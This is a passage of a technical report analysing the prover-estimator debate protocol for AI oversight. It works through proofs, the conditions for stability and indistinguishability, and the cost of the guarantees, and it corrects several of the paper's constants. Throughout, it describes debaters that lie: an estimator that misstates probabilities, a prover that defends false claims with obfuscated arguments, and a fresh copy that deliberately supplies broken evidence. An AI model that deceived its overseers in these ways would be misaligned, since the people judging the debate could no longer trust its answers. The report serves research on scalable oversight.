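| Accepts the claim, then lies about the suites | 4/9 | −2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |

An honest estimator gives the claim probability 1, so the prover is certain to receive the opening reward. After that, the prover has no error to find, and its total is 4/9.

An estimator that denies the claim gives it probability 0 and avoids the opening payment. It must then assess the three suites. If it says they are all good, the draw makes the claim true, so the prover receives 2/3 × (1 − 0) = 2/3 in round 1, and the judge's round adds nothing.

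To stay consistent with its denial, the estimator has to make the majority fail in every draw. It loses least by calling two suites bad and one good, with each pair equally likely to be the bad one. It then loses nothing in round 1, but each suite has only a one-third chance of being good under the estimator's distribution. The prover picks any of the three, the judge finds it good, and the prover receives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If the estimator called all three suites bad, it would lose a full point. Mixing the false distribution with the truth does not help the estimator either, because the prover's reward in round 1 rises by as much as its reward in the judge's round falls.

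In the last row, the estimator concedes the claim and then attacks the suites. The prover loses 2/3 in round 1 because it bet that a correct probability was too low, then wins 2/3 back from the judge. It would have done better to bet 0 in round 1, so always betting on the truth guarantees a minimum, but a cleverer prover could earn more.

If the prover had falsely answered no, an honest estimator would have given it no reward. This comparison assumes the estimator has the correct answer, which in general it does not.

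### The completeness proof

The same accounting works at any depth. Let e(k) be the estimator's error on the current claim at the start of round k, meaning the distance between p(k) and the truth. The honest prover always bets toward the truth and continues with the subclaim on which the estimator's error is largest.

The estimator's opening bit matches the correct answer with probability 1 − e(d), so the expected opening reward is r^(d+1) × (1 − e(d)).

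In round k, suppose the current claim is true. The estimator gave it probability 1 − e(k). The prover will continue with the subclaim that has the largest error, so the estimator's error on every subclaim is at most e(k−1). By stability, the draw then makes the current claim false with probability at most ρ × e(k−1). With a bet of +1, the prover receives on average at least

r^k × [(1 − ρ × e(k−1)) − (1 − e(k))] = r^k × e(k) − r^(k−1) × e(k−1).

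The last step uses r × ρ = 1. If the current claim is false, the prover bets −1 and the same bound holds. In the judge's round, the prover receives exactly e(0).

For d = 2, the sum of these amounts is

r³ × (1 − e(2)) + [r² × e(2) − r × e(1)] + [r × e(1) − e(0)] + e(0).

The terms in e(1) and e(0) cancel, and only the error in the opening probability remains. The same cancellation at any depth shows that the prover earns on average at least

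r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e(d).

Since r is at most 1, the second term is never negative, so the honest prover gets at least r^(d+1) = 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. In the game above, e(1) = 1 for a full denial, and the formula gives 4/9 + (2/3 − 4/9) = 2/3, as in the table.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this sum as the estimator's gain and number each error one higher than this report does. Their last displayed line mistakenly adds ε₀ for the judge's round. The estimator loses ε₁ in that round, which is the error left over from the round before. Replacing ε₀ with −ε₁ makes the sum equal the total they state, so the theorem still holds.

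The guarantee holds against estimators of any size, but only on average over the random draws. In the refund game, suppose the estimator concedes the claim and then gives a distribution that makes a random pair of suites bad with probability 1/10. A prover that always bets +1 loses about 0.16 in a tenth of the debates and gains about 0.51 in the rest, so its average gain is again 4/9.

The theorem also requires the prover to be able to answer every subclaim correctly, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. Without it, the stability condition would be too easy to meet. In a reply to a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language account of the protocol, Irving pointed out that one can rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that always has plenty of independent evidence. That would make the argument stable, but it would not help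 a prover who cannot answer the resulting subclaims. If provability fails for at most 1 per cent of questions and stability for at most another 1 per cent, the guarantee covers at least 98 per cent of questions.

### Why the payments have to grow

The payment in each round discourages a particular kind of lie. If the judge's round came directly after the opening, an estimator could deny the claim, save the opening payment, and then tell the truth about every subclaim, and the judge would find nothing wrong. The payments in the intermediate rounds penalize this inconsistency.

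They also have to be larger in later rounds, because a lie can shrink as the debate goes down the tree. In the refund game, an error of 1 on the claim became an error of 2/3 on each suite. If every payment had the same scale (r = 1), an honest estimator would pay the prover 1, but one who denied the claim and kept choosing lies with small payments would pay only 2/3. Lying would then be the better strategy, and in a deeper tree the liar would pay even less, (2/3)^d.

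Stability ensures that an error becomes at most ρ times smaller at each level, so payments that grow by a factor of ρ per round offset the shrinkage. A smaller r would also work, but it would reduce the honest prover's guaranteed reward, r^(d+1), for no benefit.

If the argument is less stable than the trainer assumed when setting the rewards, the estimator can lie with little penalty. Suppose the trainer has set ρ = 1.8, but the prover's claim is an AND of nine true subclaims, for which the correct value is 9. With d = 1, the honest prover should earn (1/1.8)², or about 0.31. The estimator denies the claim and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each of the nine equally likely. This is consistent with its denial, so it loses nothing in round 1. The prover then picks a subclaim and proves to the judge that it is true, but the estimator had already given that subclaim a probability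 of 8/9, so the prover earns only 1/9, or about 0.11.

The damage grows with depth. If every level is an AND of nine, the estimator can divide its error by nine each time, and at d = 4 the prover gets 1/9⁴, or about 0.00015, instead of about 0.053. The prover earns almost nothing even if both debaters know that the claim is true and can answer every question about it.

### The 2025 definition and its correction

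In the version that Brown-Cohen and Irving described in June 2025, the estimator went through the subclaims in order and gave each a conditional probability, which could depend on the truth values of the earlier ones. Stability was a condition on these probabilities. To illustrate it, they wrote that an estimator who believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent. The argument then corrects errors, reducing a 10 per cent error on every subclaim to a 5 per cent error on the main claim.

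This is plausible if the errors are more or less independent. Suppose a claim is decided by the majority of nine subclaims, all of them true, and the estimator has at most a 10 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, whatever happened with the earlier ones. Then five or more are wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But a lying estimator can make its errors occur together. With probability 18 per cent it calls a random five of the nine false, and otherwise it calls them all true. Each subclaim still has a 90 per cent chance of being called true, but the majority comes out false in 18 per cent of draws.

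The conditional definition does not apply to this estimator. Once one subclaim has come out false, each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of being false too, which is far outside the 10 per cent limit. The prover has little to gain from these large errors, because they appear only in the minority of draws where a subclaim has already come out false. A completeness proof has to cover every estimator, including this one, so it cannot assume that conditional errors are small.

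The corrected definition limits only the marginal probabilities, that is, the chance of an error on each subclaim taken separately, and lets the errors depend on each other in any way. The estimator therefore now gives a joint distribution, and the prover looks for the largest marginal error. For the majority of nine, ρ = 1.8 allows exactly the 18 per cent failure rate in the example. An argument can also no longer reduce errors, because an estimator can always get every subclaim in one sensitive block wrong together with probability ε. The result is then wrong with probability ε too, so ρ is at least 1 for every rule whose result can change.

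For robust arguments, the correction made the payments grow much more slowly. The 2025 account required them to grow by a factor of at least 1/ε per round, or 10 for ε = 10 per cent. In the corrected protocol, they grow by a factor of 1.8 for a unanimous vote of nine. Over a debate with d = 4, this raises the honest prover's guaranteed reward from about 1/100,000 to about 1/19.

The theory now covers fragile arguments too, but its guarantee for them is too weak to be very useful. Commenting on the 2025 post, Barnes noted that its definition seemed to exclude every argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs all its steps. Under the corrected definition, every split into q subclaims is stable for ρ = q, because giving each subclaim weight 1 always satisfies the companion program. A trainer can therefore admit an AND of nine subclaims by setting ρ = 9. At depth 4, the honest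 prover's guaranteed reward is then 1/59,049, which is smaller than the 1 in 6,561 chance that a challenger guessing at random would find a single false leaf.

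## Building an estimator whose answers the prover cannot tell from the truth

Suppose a prover defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument made of ten subclaims joined by AND, exactly one of which is false. The estimator identifies the claim as false but cannot identify which subclaim is false, so it gives each a one-in-ten chance of being the false one.

Every draw from this distribution makes the AND false. This matches the estimator's answer for the claim, so the prover gains nothing from the payment that checks consistency. Making each subclaim false independently with 10 per cent probability would not work, because all ten would be true in 35 per cent of draws. The prover must then pick a subclaim, to which the estimator gives a 90 per cent probability of being true, and bet on whether that probability is too low or too high. If d = 1, the judge settles this bet. A prover that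 picks at random and bets that 90 per cent is too low gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Betting that it is too high also averages zero.

Suppose the prover guesses the false subclaim correctly 30 per cent of the time. If it bets that the estimator's 90 per cent is too high for the subclaim it picks, it gains 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.20 per bet on average. The estimator can prevent this by running the prover's strategy itself to find which subclaim the prover would pick. It then gives that subclaim a 30 per cent chance of being false and splits the other 70 per cent equally among the remaining nine. The same bet now wins 0.7 in 30 per cent of debates and loses 0.3 in the rest, so its average gain is zero again.

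But the prover sees the new estimates before it picks a subclaim, and it may have an equally good hunch about another one. The estimator now gives that other subclaim only a 7.8 per cent chance of being false, when the real figure is 30 per cent, so the prover can switch to it and gain 0.22 per bet. The estimator can correct this too, but the corrections only lead to a guarantee if they eventually end, however many hunches the prover has.

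### What indistinguishable means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the goal as follows. Let x be everything on the table when the estimator has to answer, including the original question and the current subclaims, and let μ be the distribution from which x comes. Let g(x) be the truth, a distribution that puts probability 1 on the correct combination of true and false. Let h(x) be the estimator's distribution over the 2^q possible combinations. A test is a function f(x, z, h(x)) with values between −1 and 1, where z is one combination. Given a set F of tests, h is (δ, F)-indistinguishable from g if every f in F satisfies

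| E[f(x, z, h(x)) with z drawn from g(x)] − E[f(x, z, h(x)) with z drawn from h(x)] | < δ.

Both averages are over x and z. The test takes the estimates h(x) as input in both cases, because the prover sees them. The only difference is whether z is the true combination or one the estimator generated.

In the example with ten subclaims, one test computes from h(x) which subclaim the prover would pick, then returns −1 if z makes that subclaim true and 0 if z makes it false. This test averages −0.7 on the truth and −0.9 on the estimator's first distribution. The difference of 0.20 is exactly what the prover gained per bet, so an estimator that passes this test with δ = 0.01 loses less than 0.01 per bet to this way of betting. For the general proof, F contains every computation of a certain small size that calls the prover's strategy at most q times, including those that determine the debate's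 payments.

### Indistinguishable estimates can be badly wrong

In the first version of the example, the estimator gives the true combination a probability of only 10 per cent in every debate, and the prover still can't benefit. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same thing can happen with a single yes-or-no prediction. Suppose that half of a population is certain to have some outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no feasible computation can tell the two halves apart. A prediction of 50 per cent for everybody is then indistinguishable from the truth, although it is off by 50 percentage points for each person. The paper describes its positive results as a way of learning an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can expose.

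How accurate the estimates must be depends on what the prover knows. If the prover's strategy answers every subclaim correctly, one of the tests in F queries the prover for all q answers and returns 1 if z matches them and 0 otherwise. This test averages 1 on the truth, so it must average more than 1 − δ on the estimator's draws. With δ = 0.1, the estimator must therefore give the correct combination of answers an average probability of more than 90 per cent. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023) makes the same argument for yes-or-no functions. If the true function is itself among the tests, rounding an indistinguishable prediction to 0 or 1 gives the right answer on all but a small share of inputs.

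Even a well-informed prover may gain no advantage, though, if its useful knowledge covers only a small share of the questions. Dwork and colleagues show that the estimator's average error within a group equals the separation a suitable test achieves, divided by the group's share of the population. If changes to a payment system make up 5 per cent of all code changes, a test that applies only to them and returns 0 or 1 can separate the estimates from the truth by at most 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the estimator could therefore be wrong about all of them, even if the prover knew every answer. To keep the average error within this group below 0.1, δ would have to be 0.005.

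### The algorithm

The construction in Brown-Cohen and colleagues repeats the correction from the example until no test in F can separate the estimates from the truth:

1. Start with the uniform distribution, so that h(x) gives each of the 2^q combinations probability 1/2^q for every x.
2. Look for a test f in F whose average on the truth differs from its average on the estimator's draws by δ or more. If there is none, stop and return h.
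3. For every x and every combination z, add η × f(x, z, h(x)) to the probability of z if the truth had the higher average, and subtract it if the truth had the lower one. The number η is the step size.
4. The results may be negative or fail to add up to 1. Replace them, for each x, with the nearest set of numbers that is a probability distribution. This is called projection. Then return to step 2.

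The opening of a debate is the simplest case because the estimator only has to give a probability for yes. Suppose the prover's answer is right on 70 per cent of questions, δ is 0.1 and η is 0.05. The estimates start at 0.5. A test that returns 1 when z agrees with the prover's answer averages 0.7 on the truth and 0.5 on the estimator's draws. Step 3 adds 0.05 to the probability of the prover's answer, and the projection then subtracts 0.025 from each of the two probabilities, leaving the prover's answer at 0.525. After five such steps it is at 0.625. The test's two averages then differ by 0.075, which is less than δ.

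Another test may still succeed. Suppose half the questions are about the user interface, where the prover is right 90 per cent of the time, and half are about the database, where it is right 50 per cent of the time. A test restricted to the interface questions gives a separation of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.625), or about 0.14. Four more steps raise the estimates on those questions to 72.5 per cent and leave the database estimates at 62.5 per cent.

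### Why the corrections end

The proof treats the algorithm as online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of decisions when each decision's loss becomes known only afterwards. In each iteration, the estimator's loss is the separation achieved by the test that the algorithm found. Step 3 is the gradient descent update, which moves h in the direction that reduces this loss fastest.

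A theorem by Zinkevich bounds the regret, which is how much the average loss of such a series exceeds that of any fixed alternative. After T steps with suitably shrinking step sizes, the regret is at most 3DG/(2√T), where D is the largest possible distance between two candidate estimators and G is the largest possible length of a gradient. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses each loss after seeing the current decision, so it covers a prover that changes its pick whenever the estimates change.

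The fixed alternative is the truth g, whose loss is always zero because no test can separate it from itself. The estimator's loss is at least δ in every step, since otherwise the algorithm would have stopped. So the regret is at least δ.

The distances D and G are ordinary lengths of vectors, with each question weighted by its probability under μ. A probability distribution has length at most 1, so two of them are at most 2 apart and D ≤ 2. A test has a value between −1 and 1 for each of the 2^q combinations, so G ≤ √(2^q). (The paper gives G twice this value, but the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and its next line has the right constant without it.) Together these give

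δ ≤ 3 × √(2^q) / √T, and therefore T ≤ 9 × 2^q / δ².

For three subclaims and δ = 0.1, the algorithm stops after at most 9 × 8/0.01 = 7,200 steps.

A more direct argument, of a type that Dwork and colleagues use for yes-or-no predictions, also shows why the number of possible tests doesn't matter. It uses the squared distance between h and g, summed over the combinations and averaged over the questions. This distance is 1 − 1/2^q when h is the uniform distribution. If a test separates h from g by at least δ, it points at least partly towards the truth. A short calculation then shows that a step of fixed size η = δ/2^q reduces the squared distance by at least δ²/2^q. The projection can't increase the distance, because g is itself a probability distribution. The squared distance can't fall below zero, so there can be at most (2^q − 1)/δ² steps. For q = 3 and δ = 0.1, that is 700.

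Even if F contained a trillion tests, the algorithm would use at most 700 of them before it used up the distance between h and g. This limit matters for debate because the tests come from the prover's strategy, and a neural network can have any of an enormous number of strategies. The algorithm stops when no test in F can still find an error, which usually happens well before h reaches g, as it did at 62.5 per cent in the example.

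### How large the estimator is

The finished estimator stores the list of tests that the algorithm found and the size and direction of each step, so it doesn't need to store an answer for every question. Given a new x, it starts from the uniform distribution and applies the corrections in order, running each test on x. In the proof, the estimator is a circuit that can call a test from F at each gate.

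Each correction evaluates one test on all 2^q combinations and then projects the result, which takes a similar amount of work. The total is therefore on the order of 2^q × T, or 2^(2q)/δ². The number of subclaims enters twice, because there are 2^q probabilities to update and also because a test can push on all of them at once, which makes the gradient longer and increases the number of steps. With the bound of 9 × 2^q/δ² and δ = 0.1, the figures are:

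| Subclaims (q) | Combinations | Steps at most | Test evaluations per answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 7,200 | 57,600 |
| 5 | 32 | 28,800 | 921,600 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 921,600 | about 940 million |

Each test may call the prover up to q times and do further computation that grows with n, the length of the question in bits, so the soundness lemma of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the estimator's size as O(q × 2^(2q) × n/δ²). Their main theorem allows a factor of 2^(3q), which is larger than the lemma's 2^(2q).

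The paper describes this effort as comparable to the prover's. That is true in complexity theory's sense, where q and δ stay fixed while the questions get longer. In an actual system, the estimator may need tens of thousands of calls to the prover before it can assess three subclaims, which is hardly comparable. These figures are upper bounds, and a trained model could well need far fewer calls, but the proof does not show that it would.

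Dividing the subclaims into smaller groups reduces the number of test evaluations the estimator needs. For example, an AND of ten subclaims can become a tree of two-branch ANDs with a depth of four. At the same δ, the estimator then needs at most 14,400 test evaluations in each of the four rounds, instead of 940 million in one. But the debate is deeper, so errors from more rounds add up.

Cryptographers have run into the same exponential growth when imitating ℓ secret bits that are correlated with public data, where no test of size s should be able to detect the substitution. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) constructs a simulator of size O(s × 2^(5ℓ)/ε²), where ε plays the role of δ. An earlier bound grew as 2^(4ℓ)/ε⁴. For a single bit and ε = 2^(−60), a realistic security level, that earlier bound exceeded 2^256, more than the size of a table of answers for every 256-bit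 input. So the power of ε can matter as much as the power of 2. These results don't prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave lower bounds on the estimator's size as an open question. Each payment in the debate depends on the drawn combination only through the result of M or the value of a single subclaim, so a smaller construction that gets only these right may be possible.

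### Where the idea comes from

*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) traces the idea of learning as imitation to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a machine succeeds if an interrogator can't tell its answers from a person's. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) gave the mathematical version in *Regularity, boosting, and efficiently simulating every high-entropy distribution*. They proved that every function g from n-bit strings to numbers between 0 and 1, however complicated, has an efficiently computable simulator h such that every circuit up to a fixed polynomial size has nearly the same correlation with h as with g. The circuit size is fixed before the simulator is chosen, and the simulator may be larger than any of the circuits.

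This is called a regularity lemma, after a family of theorems about graphs. Szemerédi's regularity lemma divides any large, dense graph into parts that behave as if their edges were random, and Frieze and Kannan later proved a weaker version that needs less complexity. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes that the 2009 lemma implies Frieze and Kannan's version.

Researchers in algorithmic fairness arrived at the same condition while working on a different problem. A risk score can be accurate for a population as a whole but far off for a minority within it. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction to be about right in every group from some large collection. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and others introduced in 2018, also requires that among the members of each group who receive a prediction of, say, 30 per cent, about 30 per cent actually have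 the outcome. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* shows that multiaccuracy is exactly the indistinguishability of Trevisan and colleagues. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) matches multiaccuracy with the Frieze–Kannan lemma and a strict form of multicalibration with Szemerédi's.

In the debate over ten subclaims, the relevant group was the subclaims that the prover would pick, and the estimator had to be accurate on that group. Its estimates of a 10 per cent chance of being false were right for all the subclaims together, but 30 per cent of the ones the prover would pick were false.

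Dwork and colleagues combined these ideas in 2020 under the name outcome indistinguishability. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program's predictions, and tries to tell which it has. This gets easier as the board sees more of the program. It might see only the files and outcomes, or also the prediction for each patient in the sample. It might also be able to run the program on any patient, or even read the program's code. The first two levels correspond to multiaccuracy and multicalibration. If the board's tests have size s, a program of size O(s/ε²) can pass at either level.

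Letting the board run the program on patients of its choice makes the problem much harder. For tests that make m such queries, the construction by Dwork and colleagues has size s × m^O(1/ε²). With ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100. They also show that this kind of growth is unavoidable if counting the cliques in a graph (groups of vertices all connected to each other) is as hard as researchers believe.

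The definition for debate stays at the second level. Its tests receive the estimates for the current subclaims but cannot call the estimator on other questions. This is enough for Brown-Cohen and colleagues because they fix the prover's strategy before building the estimator. If both debaters ran on the same weights, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, any change to the estimator could also change the prover, so the prover's strategy could not be fixed first.

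### What the debate version changes

The 2020 definition covers only yes-or-no outcomes, but an estimator in a debate has to predict a combination of q truth values. In *Beyond Bernoulli* (2022), Dwork, Kim and colleagues extended the definition to outcomes with many possible values. Their tests can still inspect the whole predicted distribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopt this version but let tests return any number between −1 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1, because the payments in a debate are fractions and the proof uses them as tests.

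The larger change is the switch to gradient descent. *Beyond Bernoulli* uses a generalisation of multiplicative weights, a method that multiplies probabilities by correction factors. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, its running time grows linearly with the number of combinations, but also with the logarithm of the number of tests. In their setting that logarithm is about as large as the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks. Gradient descent takes longer per combination, but its running time does not depend on the number of strategies, so it is the better choice when q is small. For a network with 100 billion weights, and ignoring constants, the multiplicative-weights method would become faster only at about 37 subclaims, when neither method would be practical.

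Full multicalibration would require even more computation. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that the complexity of known constructions grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. A debate over q subclaims has 2^q outcomes, so the complexity would be doubly exponential in q. The debate proof avoids this because the estimator only has to pass tests of limited size built from one prover's strategy, up to an average error of δ.

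A debate also has several rounds, and the questions in later rounds depend on what both debaters did earlier. The proof therefore builds the estimator from the top down, starting with the opening estimates for questions drawn from μ. These estimates and the prover's strategy determine the distribution of claims and subclaims in round d, and the algorithm runs again for that distribution. The proof repeats this step for each later round. Each round gets its own list of corrections, which works only for the debates that this particular prover produces.

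In all of these constructions, the estimator is larger than the tests it has to pass, so it needs more computation than the prover. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that this isn't always necessary, because every randomised yes-or-no function has a simulator that even polynomially larger tests cannot distinguish from the function. The sizes at which this works depend on the function, although they stay below a fixed limit, so a trainer who had already chosen the size of the prover could not rely on this result. It may still be a reason to hope for smaller estimators than the debate proof provides.

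### The algorithm needs the answers

Nobody can run this algorithm. Step 2 compares a test's average on the estimator's draws with its average on the truth, and step 3 depends on which is higher. Computing the average on the truth requires the correct answers to all the subclaims, including those that neither debater can settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that obtaining the truth would take exponential time. For the false claim that a 617-digit number is prime, it would mean factoring the number.

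The finished estimator uses only the list of tests and directions, so anyone who had the list could run it without looking up the correct answers. But the list itself depends on those answers. The proof shows that a short list exists for every prover, but it gives no feasible way to construct one. As Dwork and colleagues recount, Sandroni proved a similar result in forecasting theory in 2003. He showed that there is a forecasting method that can pass any test the true probabilities would be likely to pass, but his proof does not say how to construct it.

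In medicine, data can take the place of the truth, because a hospital eventually learns which patients survived for five years. Dwork and colleagues estimate each test's average from such records. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives a method that makes predictions one at a time, for outcomes with several possible values, and keeps them indistinguishable from the actual outcomes. Some subclaims in a code review could be handled this way, because users eventually report bugs. An obfuscated argument provides no such records, because its flaw may never be found.

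Even with records of correct answers, somebody still has to find a test that separates the estimates from the truth, and there are too many tests to try if they include all small computations around a neural network. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* shows that a method that efficiently built indistinguishable predictions for every possible truth could also learn any function in the class of tests from examples, by the rounding argument above. If the class contains functions that are too hard to learn, no such method can exist, even with unlimited records. In an actual debate, training would have to produce the estimator from the debate's rewards alone, and the existence proof does not guarantee that it will.

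## From indistinguishable answers to a bound on wrong ones

For any fixed prover, there is an estimator of bounded size whose samples are indistinguishable from the true answers, up to an average difference of δ, in every test built from that prover. A trainer, however, wants to know how often the prover gives wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect indistinguishability to this error rate by showing that, against this estimator, a prover gets almost no reward beyond the opening reward for being right.

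### Bounding each payment

The opening payment is r^(d+1) if the bit drawn from the estimator's probability matches the prover's answer, and 0 otherwise. Computing it takes one call to the prover, so it is one of the tests the estimator passes, which means that replacing the drawn bit with the true answer would change the average payment by less than δ. With the true answer, the prover would receive r^(d+1) exactly when it is right, so its actual average opening payment is less than r^(d+1) × P[correct] + δ, where P[correct] is the share of questions from μ that it answers correctly.

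In each round from d down to 1, the prover receives r^k × b × (M(z) − p(k)), where b is its bet and z is the combination drawn from the estimator's distribution. The proof bounds the average of this payment in two steps.

The first step is to replace z with the true values of the subclaims. This changes the average payment by less than δ, because the payment is again a test. Given the true values, M returns the true value t of the current claim, so the payment becomes r^k × b × (t − p(k)). This is the prover's profit from betting on the estimator's error about the current claim.

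To bound that profit, the proof goes back one round, to when the current claim was still one of several subclaims. The probability p(k) is the chance that the estimator's distribution in that earlier round made this subclaim true. So the average profit is the difference between two averages of a single quantity, r^k × b × (value of the chosen subclaim), taken once over the true values and once over the estimator's draws. This quantity is a test too. It takes two calls to the prover, one to find which subclaim it picks and one to find how it bets. The profit is therefore below δ, and the payment as a whole averages less than 2δ. (For round d, the earlier round is the opening.)

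The second step keeps the prover from gaining by obfuscation. If the prover had a feasible method for picking a subclaim and correctly predicting the estimator's error on it, that method would be a test the estimator fails, and the construction would have corrected for it.

In the judge's round there is no draw to replace, so only the second step applies and the payment averages less than δ. The total slack is δ for the opening, 2δ for each of the d rounds and δ for the judge's round, or (2d + 2)δ. The paper's last line has (2d + 1)δ, one too few, but choosing δ = η/(2d + 2) makes up for it. For any η > 0, the result is

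average payoff ≤ P[correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The proof never uses stability and never assumes that anyone can answer the subclaims.

### One argument for every route

The judge's round needs more care, because the prover supplies the evidence that the judge sees. Suppose a false claim rests on two leaves. One holds only if a configuration flag is on, and the other only if it is off. At least one leaf must fail, so the estimator gives each a probability of 1/2. A prover that could see which leaf the debate had reached would report the flag as on at the first leaf and off at the second. The judge would accept the evidence either way, and the prover would gain 1/2 in every debate by betting that the probability was too low.

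A fresh copy of the prover, which has no information about the route, must give the flag a single value. If that value is "on", the second leaf fails, and the estimator can detect this by querying the copy.

The same rule also allows a trick in the other direction, which the paper doesn't discuss. In the refund game, all three test suites were good and an honest prover earned 4/9. Suppose the prover gives the right answer, but its fresh copy deliberately supplies broken evidence for every suite. An estimator that predicts the plain facts loses 4/9 to the prover at the opening, then gives the chosen suite a probability of 1. The prover bets that this is too high, the judge sees broken evidence, and the prover gains another full point.

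Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the judge's ruling with the true value of the leaf and state that this cannot lower the prover's payment, but in this example it lowers the payment by one point. The theorem still holds if "true" means, at every level, "supported by the evidence that this prover's fresh copy would give". The estimator then predicts that the argument will fail and pays nothing, not even the opening reward. The construction works for this target as it does for any other, and the upper bound remains valid because no evidence can fully support a wrong answer.

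The first replacement also depends on M. A prover could split "this change is correct" into three true statements that have nothing to do with the change. The estimator would have to label them true, M would return 1, and the prover would win its bet that the estimator's probability for the main claim was too low. So M must reject irrelevant splits, including those that only a dishonest prover would offer.

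### The equilibrium theorem

A judge could keep a liar's payoff low just by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. A low bound on that payoff becomes useful when combined with the honest prover's guaranteed reward, R = 1/ρ^(d+1).

Suppose that at equilibrium the prover is wrong on a share w of questions. By soundness, some estimator of the permitted size would hold it to (1 − w)R + η. The actual estimator is within α of its best response, so the prover earns at most

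(1 − w)R + η + α.

The prover could also switch to the honest strategy, which earns at least R on every question where the conditions for completeness hold. If stability and provability each fail on at most a share εR of questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the honest average at no less than R − 2εR. At equilibrium the prover cannot gain more than α by switching, so it already earns at least

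R − 2εR − α.

Both statements can be true only if w × R ≤ 2εR + η + 2α. With η = εR and α < εR, the right-hand side is below 5εR, so w < 5ε. The prover is therefore correct on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions.

The full list of conditions is longer than the short statement of the theorem suggests:

1. All questions come from one distribution μ. Correct answers of both kinds, yes and no, have arguments that could in principle be checked in full by consulting the judge.
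2. The combining rule gives the right result on every split it accepts, whoever proposed the split.
3. The judge answers the leaf questions correctly, neither debater can influence the random draws, and the fresh copy sees nothing of the debate.
4. A single strategy available to the prover answers every subclaim in its argument correctly, except on a share of at most εR of questions.
5. That argument is ρ-stable at every split the debate might reach, again except on a share of at most εR.
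6. The estimator's possible strategies include all circuits of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²) that can call the prover's strategies, with η = εR.
7. The debaters reach an α-approximate leader-follower equilibrium with the prover as leader, and α is below εR.

The sixth condition implicitly assumes that the estimator knows as much as the prover. A commenter on the 2025 post asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that both debaters have the same heuristics in the theoretical model, which in practice means using the same or similar AI models. If the prover is much stronger than the estimator or very different from it, he expects there to be arguments that the prover can navigate but the estimator can't defend against. Letting the estimator read the prover's thoughts or context might help keep their knowledge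 equal.

The constant 5 also needs a correction. On questions where stability or provability fails, the proof in effect assumes that the honest prover loses at most 1 by switching strategies, but a prover can lose reward in every round. With ρ = 1.5 and d = 5, the largest possible loss is 1 + 2/3 + … + (2/3)⁵, or about 2.74, and the prover also misses out on the honest reward. Using this larger loss in the same derivation gives 1 − 8.7ε instead of 1 − 5ε. To keep the 1 − 5ε bound, a trainer has to make the two kinds of failure about a third as frequent as the theorem requires.

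### What the guarantee costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no worked example, so the numbers below are this report's own calculations from their formulas, with all hidden constants set to 1. Suppose q = 3, d = 5, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 1.5, which is the value of ρ for a majority of three true subclaims. The theorem then guarantees that more than 90 per cent of answers are correct.

The honest prover's reward is R = 1/1.5⁶, or about 0.088. Multiplying it by ε gives 0.0018, which appears in four of the conditions. Stability and provability may each fail on at most one question in 570. Each debater's average payoff must also be within 0.0018 of the best it could achieve, in a game where a single debate can shift the payoff by more than two points.

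For the estimator's size, η = 0.00176 gives

q × 2^(3q) × d²/η² × n = 3 × 512 × 25/0.00176² × n ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰ × n.

The complete tree has 3⁵ = 243 leaves. Prover-estimator debate saves nothing at this size, because a prover could write out every leaf and, in doubly-efficient debate, the judge would still answer at most one question.

Because η shrinks in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1), the estimator's size grows like ρ^(2d), while the number of leaves grows like q^d. As the tree gets deeper, the estimator can therefore become smaller than the number of leaves only if ρ² < q. An AND of q true subclaims has ρ = q and never meets this condition, which rules out the most natural split of a computation, into two halves that must both be correct. A majority of nine with six true also fails, because ρ = 3 gives ρ² = q, so the estimator grows as fast as the number of leaves.

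Unanimous votes meet the condition, but the factors 2^(3q) and 1/ε² keep the estimator larger than the tree until the tree has many leaves. The table compares the estimator's size, divided by n, with the number of leaves for ε = 0.02.

| Vote, all subclaims true | ρ² | Depth at which the estimator becomes smaller | Leaves at that depth | Honest prover's guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 subclaims | 2.25 | 87 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
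| 5 subclaims | 2.78 | 49 | 2 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 9 subclaims | 3.24 | 37 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At these depths the reward for honesty is far too small to train on. The paper's method does improve on exhaustive checking in growth rate, but these formulas don't show an improvement at any size a trainer could use.

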